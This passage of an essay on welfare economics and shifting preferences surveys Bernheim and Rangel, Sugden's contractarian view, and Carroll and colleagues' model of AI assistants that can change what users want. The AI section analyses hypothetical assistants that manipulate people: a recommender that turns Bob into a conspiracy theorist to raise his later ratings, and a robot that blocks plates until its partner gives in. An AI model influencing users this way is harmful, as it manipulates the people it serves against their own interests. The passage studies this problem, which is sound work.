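For Ana, this gives a sensible but modest ranking. Running ranks below swimming and cycling because she has never gone running when she could have swum or cycled. Neither swimming nor cycling ranks above the other because she has chosen each over the other. But after four weeks in which she could only run, running would be worth 2.4 to her, and she would choose it over the other two. If we also count those hypothetical choices, the method ranks none of the three activities above another. The method can rank fewer options when a person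 could have changed in more ways.

We might avoid this by treating "cycling after two weeks of cycling" as a separate option. Such descriptions can make every option unique, as they can with history-based utility, so Bernheim and Rangel include a feature only if it would stay the same when a planner made the decision for the person. Ana's two weeks of cycling would pass this test, but the time at which she chooses fails because it refers to her as the chooser. We could then rank activities for someone with her past, which amounts to following her present tastes. To find out whether it would have been better for her to keep swimming, we would need to see her choose between whole sequences of outings, which people rarely do.

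Infante and colleagues consider this approach similar to purification because Bernheim and Rangel let economists discard choices made while confused or inattentive. The criticism seems weaker here because Bernheim and Rangel define welfare by what people choose rather than by any underlying aims, and they accept that some questions will have no answer.

### Valuing opportunity

Robert Sugden, a critic of the inner rational agent, would stop trying to satisfy preferences. Collins's review, *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, describes the aim as replacing utilitarianism with contractarianism as the moral basis of economics. A contractarian asks what arrangements everyone could agree to, and Sugden thinks people can agree to have more opportunity to get whatever they turn out to want. A town that keeps its pool open and builds cycle paths does well by this standard, even if nobody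 knows which Ana will prefer next year.

Sugden's standard suits people whose preferences move, since an opportunity to swim or cycle remains after they change their minds. It is less suited to people who want to restrict themselves. Clara paid to ensure she would get a telescope and not a guitar, and the potential addict would pay a clinic to remove her option of continuing. In both cases, the lost option counts as a loss under Sugden's standard. The standard is also difficult to apply when each of two sets of options contains something the other lacks, and it offers little help to a doctor with an unconscious patient or to anyone else choosing for another person.

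### An assistant that can change the person it serves

AI assistants and recommender systems choose on people's behalf and can also change what they want. Carroll and colleagues study this with a model that has five parts:

- a set of states of the world, s
- a set of cognitive states of the person, θ, which include whatever affects how they evaluate things
- the actions a that the assistant can take
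- the probability of each next s and θ, given the present s, θ and a
- for each θ, a reward function R_θ, which gives the value of any step from that point of view

The last part matters most, because it lets people evaluate things that would happen to them when they were in a different state of mind. In the main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and if it leaves him alone, he is his natural self. The rewards per step are:

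| Bob's point of view | Leave him alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts as his natural self and there are three steps. Leaving him alone earns 10 at each step, for a total of 30. If the assistant always shows him conspiracy theories, he hates the first step and enjoys the other two, so the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. An assistant that maximises the sum of Bob's evaluations as he makes them will turn him into a conspiracy theorist, a result his natural self would rate at −300.

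Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best from every point of view that the person could come to have. They compare eight objectives that an assistant might have in such cases:

| Objective | Standard for judging the assistant's actions | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob's point of view at each step | Rewards making him easier to please |
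| Final | His point of view at the end | Ignores what he wanted earlier |
| Initial | His point of view at the start | Can stop him from changing his mind |
| Natural shifts | The points of view he would have had without the assistant | Can still cause harmful changes |
| Constrained real-time | Real-time, but the assistant may not alter how his point of view develops | Rules out helpful changes too |
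| Myopic | His present point of view, one step ahead | Ignores later harm |
| Privileged | One point of view that somebody picks as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| Unambiguous improvement | At least as good as inaction from every point of view he could have | May allow nothing but inaction |

The final objective is even worse for Bob than the real-time one, because it favours showing him conspiracy theories when there is only one step. The initial objective protects him if he starts as his natural self. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the assistant will try to keep him one, and will turn him back into one if he recovers.

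Serving someone's initial preferences can also change them for the worse. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant with the initial objective pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he now values each step at −10. An assistant with the natural-shifts or myopic objective also pushes him into poetry.

Making the assistant more or less far-sighted doesn't solve the problem. If the real-time assistant plans only one or two steps ahead, it leaves Bob alone, because it has too little time to recover the initial loss from influencing him. But a short-sighted recommender system will offer clickbait, which users enjoy at first but later distrust the system for. A far-sighted system avoids the clickbait but influences Bob, because the later gains outweigh the initial loss.

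Carroll and colleagues also imagine a cooking game played by a person and a robot, in which doing a task makes the person enjoy it more. Let θ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much the person likes delivering onions, and 1 − θ how much they like delivering plates. Delivering an onion moves θ halfway to 1, and delivering a plate moves it halfway to 0. This is a choice-dependent utility like Ana's. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so someone who loves onions can get more enjoyment out of the game. A robot with the real-time objective may therefore block the plates until a plate-lover gives in and starts delivering onions. A robot with the initial objective may stop the same person from ever delivering an onion, even when delivering one would improve the score.

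Only the constrained objective and unambiguous improvement avoid the harmful result for Bob, Derek and the users of clickbait, but they do so by making the assistant very cautious. In Bob's case, unambiguous improvement allows nothing except leaving him alone. Each point of view has a veto, as in Wentworth's committee, and the assistant misses many of the same opportunities.

This caution may look right for Bob, but Carroll and colleagues give a second story with exactly the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to bother her. If it nudges her to exercise, she will feel energetic and be glad of the nudges, including those she gets when tired. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want the assistant to influence Bob. Because the numbers are the same, a rule that uses only the numbers can't treat the two cases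 differently.

Carroll and colleagues prove that any of the eight objectives can be rewritten as one fixed reward function over complete histories. This is history-based utility again, but each objective gives a different function, so the rewriting doesn't tell us which objective to use. Pettigrew's weighted average is another candidate, but somebody would have to choose its weights.

The examples are simple and the rewards invented, so they show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. The model also assumes that the assistant knows every point of view a person could come to have, and that we can say what would happen if the assistant did nothing. Both are hard to establish for a real newsfeed. But better knowledge of Bob's and Diana's evaluations would not remove the conflict between them.

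Franklin and colleagues suggest that people have preferences about how their preferences change, as well as about which preferences to have. The numbers leave these out, and they might distinguish the two cases. Someone may be happy to acquire a taste through learning or practice but object to acquiring the same taste through manipulation or an induced addiction. If Diana is willing to let a trainer push her, and Bob would not accept being drawn into conspiracy theories, an assistant could respect both wishes. But these preferences can change too, and once Bob believes the theories, he may approve of how he came to believe them.

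### Doing without a utility function

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and colleagues think that AI researchers should stop treating people as if they approximately maximise a utility function. Researchers commonly assume that people choose by the logit rule, which they call Boltzmann rationality. This rule allows for random mistakes but not for systematic ones, such as giving too much weight to losses. Giving each outcome a single number also implies that people can compare all outcomes, so it would misrepresent Kay, who could not rank a beach holiday against a painting course. And people construct their preferences from reasons and values. Someone may prefer one act to another because they think it kinder or more honest. A model that records only the preference leaves out this reason, which could help to predict what they will want in a new situation.

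Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest replacing the single number with several, or with a ranking that has gaps, and modelling how people apply ideas such as kindness. Their reasons for wanting richer models are good, but not all of them count against utility functions in general. They also object that the usual reward functions score one step at a time and so cannot express preferences about how things unfold, but a function over whole histories can. A utility function can also represent preferences that are consistent at a given time, whatever reasons they rest on.

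The argument is stronger when preferences change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that it is then unclear what satisfying a person's preferences would mean. They propose that an assistant should instead follow the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate for each role. A personal trainer may push a tired client who has signed up for it, but nobody signs up to have a newsfeed change their beliefs about the world. Under such standards, an assistant could treat Diana and Bob differently even though their rewards are identical. Some conflicts would remain. Diana may have signed up when she was energetic and want to cancel whenever she is tired, so the standards would have to specify which decision the trainer should respect.
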